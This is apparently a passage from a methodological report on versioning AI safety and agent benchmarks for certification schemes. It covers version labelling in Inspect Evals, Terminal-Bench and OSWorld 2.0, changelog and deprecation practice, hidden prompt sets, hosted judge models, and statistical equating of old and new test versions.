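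In semantic versioning, an update is safe if the user's own program keeps running. With a measurement, everything can keep running while the result changes. Storywrangler, a data platform at the University of Vermont, applies semantic versioning to datasets and counts corrected values in an unchanged format as a patch, the smallest version step. Programs that read the dataset need no changes. But if a certificate depended on one of the corrected values, its holder could lose it because of a patch.

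Whether two versions are comparable also depends on what the reader wants to know. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 and found that the two rankings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 is perfect agreement). No agent moved by more than three places, but individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points. A buyer who wanted a rough ranking could have used either version, but a certifier with a fixed pass mark could not have treated them as interchangeable, because an agent a few points below the mark on one might have been well above it on the other.

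Small changes to a safety test can also add up, whereas a program that still works after each of ten software patches works after all ten. If each of ten corrections to the test raises a chatbot's violation rate by 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice, the rate goes from 1% to 1.5%. A publisher that checks each version only against the previous one would miss this, so it should also compare each new version with the one that certificates are based on.

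### Inspect Evals: a number for comparability and a letter for use

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each of the two meanings of "compatible" its own symbol, in labels of the form N-X, such as 3-D. The number N rises when a change could make results for the same model incomparable. This includes changes to the prompts, the template, the dataset, the scoring logic or any setting that affects how the model behaves, and bug fixes that affect results. The letter X advances when a change could break a user's commands, such as renaming the setting "max_toks" to "max_tokens".

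A new task starts at 1-A, and neither the number nor the letter ever goes back. If the scoring of a task at 1-C changes, the task becomes 2-C. If its commands change at the same time, it becomes 2-D. The documentation gives the example of MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. MASK is at 2-A, so its results may have stopped being comparable once, but its commands have not changed.

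A certificate holder could usually ignore the letter and watch the number. Testers still need to record their settings. If the maintainers add an optional setting and leave the default unchanged, only the letter changes, but a tester who uses the new option may get a different score under the same label.

The version number rises by one whether the maintainers have fixed a single prompt or replaced the whole dataset, and a holder cannot tell from it what to do next. Tasks in the same evaluation also share version changes. FORTRESS, for instance, has one task with adversarial prompts and one with benign prompts. Correcting the benign prompts would raise the number on both, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the adversarial results were out of date.

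The whole collection, which users install as one software package, also has ordinary semantic version numbers. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, a new evaluation is a minor change to the package, and a fix to a scorer is a patch. A scorer fix can therefore break comparability and move a task from 1-A to 2-A, while the package number changes only at the patch level. Anyone who cites an Inspect Evals result should give the task version, because the package number alone makes such a break look trivial.

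### Terminal-Bench: a number for the work to be done

Terminal-Bench keeps the three numbers of semantic versioning but ties each to the work that a change causes. In its Terminal-Bench 4.0 announcement, the team lists what counts as what:

- **Major (re-run):** new tasks, corrected prompts, changed data or tools, and different time or memory limits for the agent.
- **Minor (re-grade):** fixes to tests that were too strict or that agents could cheat, and a re-tuned judge.
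- **Patch (reuse):** new documentation, repairs to an unreliable reference solution, and pinning, which means fixing an outside dependency at one version.

Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, applies these rules to each task separately. Terminal-Bench explains that the version of the whole dataset then goes up by the largest increase among its tasks. Correcting one task's prompt therefore creates a new major version of the dataset, even though only that task has to be re-run.

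Re-grading works only if somebody has saved what the agent produced. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run the agent and the grading program in separate containers and stored the agent's files in between. Those files can be databases, source code or music scores. A chatbot test needs only the text of the answers, which is much easier to store. A certification scheme could require testing bodies to keep that text for as long as the certificate lasts.

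For version 4.0, the team gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because the newest models always solved them. The release became 4.0 instead of 3.1 because new time limits count as a major change. The announcement also includes removing a task among the changes that require re-running, but this is less obvious, because a maintainer can drop a task from an old result and recalculate the average without running anything.

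A major version also gives the team a chance to make other expensive changes. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the benchmark's reviewers, describes a full re-run as the moment to change anything that affects every task. Grouping changes this way would also benefit certificate holders, who would rather pay for one new test than three.

The rule for pinning is doubtful. If the maintainers pin a dependency before it changes, old results remain valid and a patch is the right label. If the dependency has already changed and broken the task, as happened in version 2.0, pinning it to a working version can turn failures into passes, so at least the runs made after the breakage would need repeating.

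For anyone with a certificate, the scheme's main weakness is that the amount of work a change takes is a poor guide to how far scores will move. Between 2.0 and 2.1, agents' pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to above 50% after repairs that centred on the grading. Buchanan and colleagues attribute about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks to these five. Yet a change to grading alone would be minor under the current rules. Adding 500 prompts to a 12,000-prompt safety test would be a major change, but if a chatbot with a 1% violation rate failed 2% of the new prompts, its overall rate would rise only to 130 ÷ 12,500 = 1.04%.

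Older Terminal-Bench labels follow other conventions. Version 2.1 changed instructions and resource limits, so today's rules would have made it 3.0. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboards* page requires submissions for "1.0" to use a package numbered 0.1.1. When version 3.0 appeared on Harbor's public hub in July 2026, Shaw (2026) labelled it an alpha that would keep changing in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, and advised developers to cite the exact version tag and the matching leaderboard. The hub page lists 75 tasks, one more than the team announced at launch, and without the tag a reader cannot tell which set a score refers to.

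### OSWorld 2.0: a date and a list of parts

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong publishes OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether AI agents can carry out long office and creative tasks on a desktop computer. Epoch AI noted that the task instructions in the lab's original OSWorld kept changing, which made comparisons over time uncertain. After a major repair in July 2025, the lab introduced the name OSWorld-Verified but left the data and code at the same addresses (XLANG Lab, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). On the project page, *OSWorld*, the lab asked people who ran the latest version to compare their results with the new ones.

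*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a release manifest for the successor benchmark, which lists every part that defines a release. The manifest contains tags for the task dataset, the code and the simulated websites, the system image for each cloud provider, and hashes of the tasks. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and it changes completely if even one character of the file changes. Anyone with the tasks can recalculate the hashes to check that they haven't changed.

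Yuan and colleagues use release v2026.06.24 in their paper. If the release needs a correction, the team creates new tags and a new manifest and leaves the old ones unchanged. Each run also records its release and image, to separate official results from local experiments. The paper allows comparisons only within one release.

This is the best of the three schemes for identifying exactly what somebody ran. But a date doesn't indicate how much changed, and the comparison rule treats a corrected typo like a new set of tasks. The best-scoring system in the paper cost about $72 per task, so repeating all 108 tasks to get a result under a new release would cost about $7,800, even if the release only fixed a typo.

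### Six changes under three schemes

None of the three teams designed its scheme for certificates. The table applies their rules to six changes that the publisher of a safety test might make. The corrected label belongs to a prompt about medicines that the publisher had filed under the wrong hazard, so the judge applied the wrong rules to the answers.

| Change | Inspect Evals | Terminal-Bench | OSWorld 2.0 |
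|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in one prompt | N rises | Major: re-run that prompt | New release |
| Corrected label | N rises | Minor: re-grade the saved answers to that prompt | New release |
| 500 new items | N rises | Major: run the new items | New release |
| New judge | N rises | Minor: re-grade all saved answers | New release if the change is in the code; the manifest has no entry for the judge |
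| New language | No rule: a new task at 1-A, or a new option that advances X | No rule: major if the prompts join the same dataset | No rule |
| Moved pass mark | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All three schemes call for a stronger response to the typo than its effect justifies. One prompt in 12,000 can move the violation rate by at most 0.008 percentage points, which matters only to a system right at the pass mark. Terminal-Bench at least limits the extra work to the one prompt. A certification scheme could add a tolerance, letting a certificate stand without further checks as long as the combined corrections since the certified version could not have moved the holder's result across the pass mark.

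Inspect Evals and the Terminal-Bench rules disagree most seriously about the new judge. Inspect Evals treats it as a break in comparability, while the Terminal-Bench rules count it as a minor change because nobody has to run the chatbot again. Terminal-Bench is right that re-grading takes little work, but Inspect Evals is right about comparability, because all the verdicts may change. Old and new scores should not appear in the same table until someone has re-graded the old responses with the new judge. A certificate holder who has learned from ordinary software that minor versions are harmless would wrongly assume that the scores are still comparable.

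When a benchmark adds a language, the simplest solution is to make the language a separate part of the name, with its own version number, rather than use a single sequence of numbers for all languages. If a publisher adds French prompts to an English test but keeps them as a separate test, the English results don't change, so the English version number should stay the same. If the publisher instead calculates one overall score for both languages, that score can't be compared with any earlier one.

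The versioning schemes have no rule for a moved pass mark, which is reasonable because the mark belongs to the certification scheme. Issuing a new benchmark version when only the pass mark changes would wrongly suggest that the old scores need checking. The certification scheme should number its own rules. A certificate might then refer to "English, benchmark version 2.3.0, manifest of 1 October 2026, scheme rules version 5". The manifest would name the judge, and the scheme rules would set the pass mark. This proposal would let a reader see at once whether the test or the required score had changed.

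### Hidden prompts and moving labels

Some version names are designed to refer to different versions over time. According to Meridian Labs, users of Harbor can select a dataset by its hash, its revision number, a tag or the word "latest". Storywrangler also has a "latest" slot, which each new upload overwrites, but its system blocks reuse of numbered versions. A "latest" label is convenient during development but useless on a certificate, because in a year it may refer to a different test.

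Outsiders cannot see whether the contents of a secret test have changed under the same version label. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts hidden and plans to replace worn-out ones from a reserve. Suppose a publisher replaced 600 of 12,000 prompts every quarter without changing the version number, and a chatbot failed 1% of the old prompts but 3% of the new ones. Its violation rate would be 1.1% after one quarter. After a year, with 2,400 prompts replaced, the rate would be 1.4%, and a chatbot that had passed comfortably would fail under the same version number. MLCommons has not announced that it will rotate prompts under an unchanged label, but it should state its rule before the first certificates depend on it.

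Hashes can make a change to hidden prompts visible without revealing the prompts. The publisher posts a hash of every prompt on the day of release. When it later retires the prompts and makes them public, anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that these were the prompts in the test. Until then, an auditor with confidential access can make the same check. Comparing the lists of hashes for two versions would also show how many prompts they share.

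A developer that suspected a certain sentence was in the test could hash it and look for a match among the published hashes, so the publisher should add a long random string to each prompt before hashing it and keep the string secret until the prompt is retired. The string has to stay the same from one version to the next, or unchanged prompts will look new. Even then, a hash only proves that a file is unchanged, not that the testing body used that file or that the prompts in it were any good.

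### Judges that a provider can withdraw

A publisher can store a benchmark's prompts and code indefinitely, but often can't store the model used as a judge. OSWorld 2.0 uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic runs on its own servers, for checks that ordinary code cannot make. It also uses the model to simulate the user whom an agent can ask for missing information. Yuan and colleagues include neither role in their list of the manifest's parts. The tagged code may specify the model, but once Anthropic withdraws it, nobody will be able to repeat a test under v2026.06.24 exactly.

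In OSWorld 2.0 the effect on the average score would probably be small, because the judge decides only 11.5% of it. Yuan and colleagues compared four possible judges with human verdicts on 20 tasks. With verdicts weighted by their effect on the score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the humans 98.6% of the time and the weakest judge 93.6%. Even if all the weakest judge's errors went in one direction, they would shift the average score by only about 0.7 percentage points (6.4% of 11.5%). In a test like AILuminate, where the judge decides every verdict, a similar error rate could be several times larger than the violation rate.

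The safest choice is a judge model whose weights the publisher holds and can hash. If the publisher must use a hosted model, the identifier should give the provider's exact dated version and the settings, because a general product name may later point to a different model. Even these details may not guarantee identical verdicts. Yuan and colleagues could set Claude's temperature to zero to reduce randomness, but the GPT-5.4 models had no such setting, so they ran those judges three times and averaged the results.

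Test software can also choose a judge without the user noticing. A sample changelog entry from Inspect Evals describes a fix to how StrongREJECT, a test of jailbreak resistance, selects its judge when the user has not assigned one, and lists the new task version as 2-B. But if users can assign their own judges, two results labelled 2-B may still come from different judges, so the judge's name has to appear next to the version.

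When a provider announces that it will withdraw a judge, the publisher should close the version to new results on that date and start a new one with another judge. Results from the closed version keep their old label. While the old judge is still available, the publisher can have both judges grade any saved answers. This is the only chance to measure the difference between the judges directly.

### Citing and comparing AILuminate results

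MLCommons has stricter rules on citing results than any of the three projects above. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that states its overall grade to name the tested system, the language, the full name of the benchmark and the version. A footnote must give the date the company retrieved the result from the MLCommons website. Readers cannot tell from that date when MLCommons ran the test, so they cannot tell which prompts were in use.

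Companies may compare an official result only with results from the same benchmark, version and language. A developer therefore cannot advertise that its chatbot improved between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the benchmark, or that it is safer in French than in English. The rule is sensible as long as nobody has measured how the versions differ. Companies may combine several grades into one figure if they list each grade and explain the method, but MLCommons does not endorse the combined figure.

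MLCommons also forbids anyone to publish unofficial results, including those from its practice tests. This stops companies from advertising a score they obtained after many attempts, but it also prevents independent researchers from publishing a comparison of the same chatbots on two versions of the practice test.

The version number does not identify the judge either. AILuminate's online practice test uses the same private judge as the official test, while the offline practice test uses an open-source one. MLCommons still writes "(v1.0)" in its example of how a company may report an offline practice result internally, so readers have to know from the name of the test that a different judge was used.

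MLCommons labels its French test inconsistently, as the conflict between its FAQ and its overview already suggested. Its announcement of 11 February 2025 called the French test v1.1 and the English one v1.0 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). The web address of the French results page, however, contains "1.0" and a code for French. The page's text describes "AILuminate v1.0" as a test in English, and its list of limitations refers to v0.5.

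The most likely explanation is harmless. MLCommons may have used 1.1 for the release that added French to the suite and 1.0 for the first French test, then copied the English page's text without updating it. The announcement doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it applies 1.1 to the French test itself. These pages contain no evidence of two different French tests.

Still, a company that wants to cite its French grade has to give a version number and cannot be sure which one is correct. If one company writes v1.0 and a competitor writes v1.1, the same-version rule forbids a comparison that is probably valid. MLCommons could fix this by correcting the page and publishing a short table that lists, for each label it has used, a single set of prompts, judge and reference system.

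## Writing the changelog and giving notice of a change

Certificate holders can see from a new version number that a benchmark has changed, but they need the changelog, the dated public record of changes, to find out whether they have to do anything. A useful entry states what changed and why, which items or categories the change affects, and how far scores moved when the publisher measured them. It also states whether old results are still comparable with new ones, and what certificate holders have to do by what date. Changelogs for AI benchmarks seldom include these required actions and deadlines, since hardly any certificates depend on the benchmarks yet.

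### Effect and comparability

τ²-bench tests AI agents on customer-service tasks. Its release 1.0.0 changed the grading criteria of 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and the changelog listed the fixes without warning that scores might no longer be comparable. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-graded 800 saved conversations under the new criteria and found that 77 verdicts flipped, some in each direction. Models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 percentage points, and two models changed places.

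For release 1.0.1, the maintainers warned that banking scores were not comparable with earlier ones. They said the grading fixes would only raise scores, except for one corrected answer that might turn a pass into a fail. Liu found no case where it did. The ranking still changed, with gemini-3-flash moving from ninth place to a tie for fifth. But if certificates with a fixed pass mark had depended on the test, their holders would have known from the changelog that their systems would almost certainly still pass.

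A publisher can report in detail how correcting a single item affects a benchmark's results. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. He later found that he had taken one answer from a 2017 review, although the national guideline had changed in 2020. His changelog entry for release 1.4.1 names the question and says that he rescored the saved answers without rerunning any model. The accompanying paper gives the reason for the correction and reports that 18 models gained 0.7 percentage points and eight lost the same amount. It also reports that the correction did not settle his main question, whether the best model clears a 95% threshold. A certificate holder would similarly want to know how a correction affects whether its system clears the pass mark.

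Epstein also states which releases are comparable. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 only added models, so earlier scores could still be compared with the new ones, whereas versions 1.1 and 1.2 changed how he scored some questions. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that protect power grids from faults, makes this distinction between parts of a test. Its version 1.1.0 has new data splits for one group of tasks, while the unchanged splits and their results keep the label 1.0.0. A safety benchmark that revised only its fraud prompts could likewise keep the old label for the results on every other hazard.

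### Tracing a change in Inspect Evals

In Inspect Evals, a contributor who changes a test writes a changelog fragment, a small file with one line for each change. Under the project's policy, each line gives the test's name, its new version if that has changed, and a description. The maintainers merge the fragments into one changelog when they release the software package. Because contributors write each line when they make the change, nobody has to reconstruct it weeks later.

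Each test whose version has changed has its own changelog, so users of one test do not have to search through changes to the others. The software also records the versions of the test and the installed packages in every result log, so readers can later tell which version of the test produced it.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows how these records work together with an example from MLE-Bench, which has AI agents compete in old machine-learning contests. A user runs GPT-4o, which produces a valid entry in 90.9% of the contests. The user then upgrades the package and runs GPT-5, which scores 95.5%. The first log lists version 3-A and the second lists 4-B. Because the comparability number has gone up, the user looks up 4-B in the MLE-Bench changelog. In the entry, dated 26 February 2026, the user finds that the time limit for each contest went up to six minutes. Some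 or all of the improvement may therefore come from the extra time.

The user can now run GPT-4o on version 4 or install the old package and run GPT-5 on version 3. In the example, GPT-4o scores 92.0% on version 4, and GPT-5 scores 94.0% on version 3. Either way the gap shrinks to less than four points, well within the margin of error. (Inspect Evals says that the numbers are illustrative.)

A companion guide, Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, reports that GPT-4o beats the median score in 45.5% of contests on version 3-A and 59.1% on 4-B, and attributes the difference to the longer time limit. That is plausible, but the difference is only three contests out of 22. Even if only those three results changed, chance alone would move all three in the same direction one time in four. A changelog entry that reports an effect should also give its margin of error.

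The changelog on the Inspect Evals page for *MLE-bench* explains some changes better than others. Between 16 February and 21 April 2026, the comparability number rose from 2 to 7. In the entry for 7-E, the maintainers explain that a new default agent adds a reminder to submit, which "may bias models toward earlier submission". In the entry for 6-D, they say only that they updated a pinned commit, and give its code, so a reader would have to compare two versions of the software to learn what the update did. No entry gives a measured effect. Measuring one would mean running agents through the contests again, which is a lot to ask of maintainers when no certificate depends on the result. If one did, the certification scheme should pay for the measurement.

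### Changes that need a new release

Some changes need a line in the changelog but no new version. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for these changes and for those that do need a new version. The benchmark contains 9,740 "skills", which are packages of instructions that AI agents can install, and tests whether security software can recognise the malicious ones.

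| Event | New release of the data? | What the maintainers do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer documentation or a corrected citation | No | Record it in the changelog and leave the data alone |
| Clarified licence | No | Change what they distribute, if necessary, and keep a record of the old policy |
| Corrected label or content | Yes | Recalculate whatever depends on it |
| Added, removed or updated source | Yes | List the differences and check again for duplicates and conflicting labels |
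| New way of splitting the data for a test | New version of the test procedure | Keep the original split available |
| New system on the leaderboard | No | Record its settings and the release it took |

The old release always stays available and unchanged, even if some of its labels turn out to be wrong. This suits certificate holders, because an auditor can still repeat the test named on the certificate. But someone who downloads the old release may never see the correction. Liu describes this problem at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose maintainers confirmed three errors within five weeks of his report. They put notes on the website, but the downloadable files still contain the uncorrected numbers. He recommends that the archive itself include a machine-readable errata file with the affected records and the rule for correcting them.

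The table has no row for a new judge, because Wang and colleagues compare each detector's answer with a fixed label. A safety benchmark would have to add a row for it.

### Deprecation reports and notices

A publisher or authority that withdraws all or part of a benchmark needs to provide more than a line in the changelog. San Joaquin and colleagues propose a deprecation report that gives the reasons and evidence, the affected parts, a timetable, alternatives, and guidance on how to read old results. It also includes a contact and explains how researchers can still access the withdrawn material.

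Two sample reports describe real faults but use invented dates. The first withdraws part of SWE-bench, the older coding test from which OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified. The withdrawal is announced in May 2025 and takes effect in November, and the report states that old results are no longer valid for comparison. The second, for a smaller version called SWE-bench Lite, allows three months and tells readers to exclude the faulty tasks and reassess the models on the rest. The second approach is much better for a certificate holder, whose old result may still be valid after the recalculation. Neither sample estimates how much scores will change.

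The first sample also recommends SWE-bench Verified as the replacement, but OpenAI itself dropped that benchmark only three months after the sample's invented deadline. A report should therefore include the audit of the replacement.

San Joaquin and colleagues want the notice to appear wherever the benchmark first appeared, with a visible mark like the one journals put on retracted papers. Users whose results may become invalid should be told directly. The certification scheme is the obvious choice to notify certificate holders, because it knows who they are and the benchmark's publisher may not. The scheme can also borrow criteria from *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard for companies that change their AI models after release. Its criteria are whether a company has a dedicated changelog page, discloses changes that affect safety, publishes the changelog in a form software can read, and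 notifies developers.

SPEC, which publishes some of the best-known benchmarks of computer speed, offers a precedent. Its notice retiring the CPU 2017 suite gave exact dates, so submitters could tell what to do on any given day. Until 10 August 2026, companies could submit results for the old suite alone. From then until 2 November, SPEC published a CPU 2017 result only alongside one for the new suite on the same computer configuration. After that it accepted no more CPU 2017 results, and it lists the suite as retired as of 17 November. Companies may still use the suite internally, but anyone who publishes a result from it must plainly disclose that it is retired.

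Notice of a small change can be much shorter. When SPEC (2019) released version 1.1 of the same suite on 10 September, it told submitters in two sentences that they had to use the new version from 26 November and that its results were comparable with those from version 1.0.

### Changes to hidden items

Epstein could explain his correction fully because the question was public. He keeps 112 of his 142 questions hidden, and a publisher that corrects a hidden question has to explain the change without revealing the question.

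A public changelog can safely include the number of changed items in each category, the kind of fault and the measured effect. Descriptions of individual items are riskier. Epstein says one hidden question concerns an antibiotic dose in the guideline on ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, and that eight of 28 models gave a dose from another country's guidance. A developer could train its model on that guideline without ever seeing the question. In a safety test, an entry that described a new disguise for a harmful request would let developers block that disguise without blocking similar ones.

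Reissued scores can also reveal which hidden prompts a system failed. Suppose a publisher removes one hidden prompt and reissues every system's exact violation count. A developer whose count falls from 120 to 119 then knows that its chatbot failed that prompt. MLCommons doesn't tell companies which AILuminate prompts they failed, and repeated corrections of this kind would undo that policy. Publishers can avoid this by correcting hidden items in batches and rounding the scores.

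Retired items are easier to disclose, because the publisher can release them in full. It should first check that no prompts from the same template remain in use. If an item contains dangerous details, the publisher can remove those, as Wang and colleagues did with five malicious skills that contained passwords or other credentials. For new items, the publisher could add a few prompts of the same kind to its practice set, so that holders see what to expect.

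An outside auditor can check the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The publisher would show the auditor the old and new items, the evidence for the fault, and the saved answers and verdicts behind the reported effect. The auditor could then recalculate the effect, read a random sample of the replaced prompts to see whether they had the stated fault, and compare the files with any hashes the publisher posted earlier. (Epstein notes that his hidden questions lack a published hash.) The public would get a short signed statement with the number of items checked and any disagreements.

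### A good entry and a bad one

The following entry is for an invented English-language safety test with 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. The publisher wrote everything except the instructions to certificate holders, which come from the certification scheme.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | English version 3, 1 February 2027. Follows version 2. |
| Change | The publisher replaced 200 of the 1,000 fraud prompts. The other prompts, the scoring rules, the judge and the test software are the same. |
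| Reason | On 9 January a user found the 200 old prompts on a public website. |
| Measured effect | Ten systems answered the new prompts, and the publisher kept their verdicts on the other 11,800. Overall violation rates rose by 0.08 percentage points on average (range 0.02 to 0.18). Fraud rates rose by 1.0 point on average (range 0.2 to 2.2). |
| Old results | Do not compare overall or fraud rates between versions 2 and 3. Results for the other 11 hazards remain comparable. |
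| Certificate holders | By 30 April, have the testing body run the certified chatbot on the 200 new prompts. The pass mark stays at 1.2%. The scheme will suspend certificates without a new result on 1 May. |
| Evidence | The old prompts in full, hashes of the new ones, and the auditor's statement. |
| Questions and appeals | Contact the scheme's office. The deadline for appeals is 1 March. |

A company whose chatbot had 120 violations on version 2, a rate of 1%, can estimate its new result. With the average increase, it would have 130 violations, or 1.08%. With the largest increase among the ten systems, it would have 142, or 1.18%, and still pass. The company can book a test of 200 prompts and expect to keep its certificate, though its chatbot could do worse than any of the ten.

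A second company has 138 violations. The average increase would take it to 148, or 1.23%, and it would fail. It has three months to improve how its chatbot handles fraud, but the improved chatbot would count as a new system and need the full test, so it should start at once.

Suppose the entry had read "Version 3: minor fixes and improvements." Neither company would learn of the deadline, and both could lose their certificates on 1 May, including the one that would probably have passed. They would not know that the old fraud prompts had leaked, which casts doubt on their own low fraud rates, or that their results for the other hazards were unaffected. They could not appeal either, because the entry would give no reason for them to dispute. And a customer who saw a chatbot's fraud rate go from 1% on version 2 to 2% on version 3 would probably blame the chatbot, although that is the average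 increase for systems that had not changed.

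## Replacing test items or the judge while keeping scores comparable

The measured effect in a changelog entry has to come from an experiment. Certificate holders may only need to know the average shift in scores if a publisher replaces 200 prompts, but if it replaces all 12,000, or the judge, they need to know what their old score would be on the new version. Examination boards face this problem every year, because they write new questions and still have to treat this year's candidates like last year's. They solve it with equating, a statistical conversion of scores on one version of a test into scores on another that measures the same thing. Few AI benchmarks come with such a conversion, so most of the methods in this section come from educational testing.

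### When a conversion is valid

Testing specialists usually set five conditions for equating. The two versions must measure the same thing, and measure it equally precisely. The conversion must work in both directions, so if 1% on the old version becomes 2% on the new one, 2% must convert back to 1%. An ordinary regression line fails this condition because it pulls predictions towards the average in both directions. Test takers should have no reason to prefer one version to the other. The conversion should also be the same whichever group of test takers supplies the data.

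New fraud prompts that follow the old specification can meet these conditions. Long conversations can't meet them as replacements for single questions, because a chatbot may handle one well and the other badly. A much shorter test is too imprecise. Suppose a publisher replaces 12,000 prompts with 1,200 equally difficult ones, and the highest violation rate allowed is 1.2%. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 1.5% would pass the long test about once in 330 attempts and the short one about once in five, so its developer would much rather take the short test.

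If the versions measure different things, their scores can only be matched more loosely, in what is called a concordance. The SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests, cover different material, so their publishers offer a table that pairs scores reached by about the same share of students. A student with a given SAT score won't necessarily get the matching ACT score, and a different group of students would produce a different table.

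### Bridge studies and other ways to collect the data

The most direct method is a bridge study, in which the same systems take both versions of the benchmark. Examination boards often can't do this, because students get tired and learn from the first test. A chatbot that starts fresh with each prompt has neither problem, so a bridge study requires little more than running the extra prompts.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, recommend bridge studies for tests of AI agents. They would link two versions into one series only if all systems' scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking stays stable, and would otherwise treat the versions as separate tests. They set no thresholds for either condition.

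A bridge study needs systems that still exist. If the old ones are gone, the publisher can keep some old prompts in the new version as anchors. Suppose version 2 keeps 3,000 old prompts, on which a group of older systems averaged 2%. A group of current systems averages 1% on these anchors and 3% on the 9,000 new prompts. The older systems' average on the anchors was about twice as high, so they would probably have averaged about 6% on the new prompts.

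The third method is to draw both versions at random from one large pool of prompts. The versions then differ in difficulty only by chance, so scores need no conversion. AILuminate's practice and official sets are such a pair. If MLCommons filled gaps in the official set with random draws from the same pool, old and new scores would stay comparable. Prompts that it commissions two years later, or selects for how well they separate systems, are not random draws from that pool, so they need a bridge study.

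### A worked conversion

Suppose a publisher replaces all 12,000 prompts and runs four systems on both versions with the same judge.

| System | Old violation rate | New violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1% |
| B | 1% | 2% |
| C | 2% | 4% |
| D | 4% | 8% |

Linear equating matches the averages and the spreads of the two sets of scores. An old score x becomes

y = μ_new + (σ_new ÷ σ_old)(x − μ_old),

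where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. The averages here are 1.875% and 3.75%, and the new spread is twice the old one, so the formula reduces to y = 2x. An old result of 1% corresponds to 2%.

Equipercentile equating matches ranks instead. If F(x) is the share of systems that score x or lower on the old version, and G(y) is the same share for the new version, then

y = G⁻¹(F(x)).

System B has the second-lowest rate on both versions, so 1% again becomes 2%. This method can fit a curved relationship, but it needs far more than four systems. With so few, it gives little basis for converting an old score of 3%.

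The factor of two has a margin of error. The four systems had 900 violations in total on the old prompts and 1,800 on the new ones. If those verdicts were independent, the 95% range for the converted score would be about 1.8% to 2.2%. But the systems answered the same prompts, and a prompt that produces a violation in one system often produces one in others. In the extreme case, where every prompt that produces a violation in a safer system also produces one in all the less safe systems, the range widens to about 1.8% to 2.3%.

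This range applies only to the conversion. An individual chatbot's scores also depend on luck with the prompts in each version, so one that scored 1% on the old version could easily score anywhere between 1.6% and 2.5% on version 2.

### A system that breaks the pattern

Another system, E, also scored 1% on the old version but scores 6% on the new one. E has 720 violations on the new prompts and B has 240, a difference too large to be chance.

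With E included, linear equating converts 1% to 2.8%, equipercentile equating converts it to 4%, and the ratio of total violations gives 2.5%. None of these figures is accurate for B or E. A better formula wouldn't help, because any formula based only on the old score must give both systems the same result.

The publisher should not drop E as an outlier, because E is the best evidence that the two versions measure different things. It should first compare E's results by hazard and by type of prompt. Perhaps many of the new prompts present a harmful request as fiction, and E's developer never trained the chatbot to recognise that. If all the extra violations come from those prompts, the publisher can convert scores on the rest and report results on those prompts separately, with no link to the old version. If the extra violations are spread across the test, the publisher can offer at most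 a concordance, and systems that score near a pass mark have to take the new version.

Four well-behaved systems could also have come from developers with similar training methods. A useful panel therefore includes safe and unsafe systems from several developers. It also includes some open-weight models, which the publisher can store and rerun at the next version change. The publisher can check the conversion by recalculating it with one developer's systems left out at a time and confirming that it barely changes.

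### Item response theory

Linear and equipercentile equating work with total scores. Item response theory starts from the answers to individual items and estimates how difficult each item is and how able each test taker is. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compare its three usual models. The fullest gives the probability that system i answers item j correctly as

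P = c_j + (1 − c_j) ÷ (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j))).

Here θ_i is the system's ability and b_j is the item's difficulty. The discrimination a_j determines how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones, and c_j is the chance that a very weak system gets the item right. Setting c_j to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and also setting a_j to 1 gives the one-parameter or Rasch model. In a safety test, a correct answer is an acceptable one, and ability is the tendency to give such answers.

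In the worked example, systems A to D fit the one-parameter model well. Their violation rates p, measured on the scale ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), each move by 0.70 to 0.74, as they would if the new prompts were all harder by about the same amount.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so two separate calibrations produce numbers that don't match. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports how much this can matter. One test taker's estimate moved by 69% of the spread of scores when the other test takers changed, although the items stayed the same. To put new results on the old scale, the publisher calculates θ_old = Aθ_new + B. In the mean-sigma method,

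A = σ_old ÷ σ_new and B = μ_old − Aμ_new,

where μ and σ describe the anchors' estimated difficulties in the two calibrations. If the same systems took both versions, their abilities can take the place of the difficulties. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, linked separately calibrated groups of items in this way, using more than 3,000 models.

Once the items share a scale, each system can take a different selection of them, and the publisher can add new items without repeating the whole bridge study. This is difficult for safety tests because violations are rare. Li and colleagues discard any item that more than 95% of models answer correctly, because it does little to distinguish between them. On a test where systems violate 1% of the time on average, that rule would remove at least 80% of the prompts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*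 (2026) builds a scale from a fixed set of Rasch-calibrated anchors, which has a related limit. If a new model is much stronger or weaker than the models used for calibration, too few anchors are near its level to place it accurately, and the method has to generate new items for it. For a safety test with few violations, a bridge study on total scores is usually more realistic.

### Anchors that leak or change

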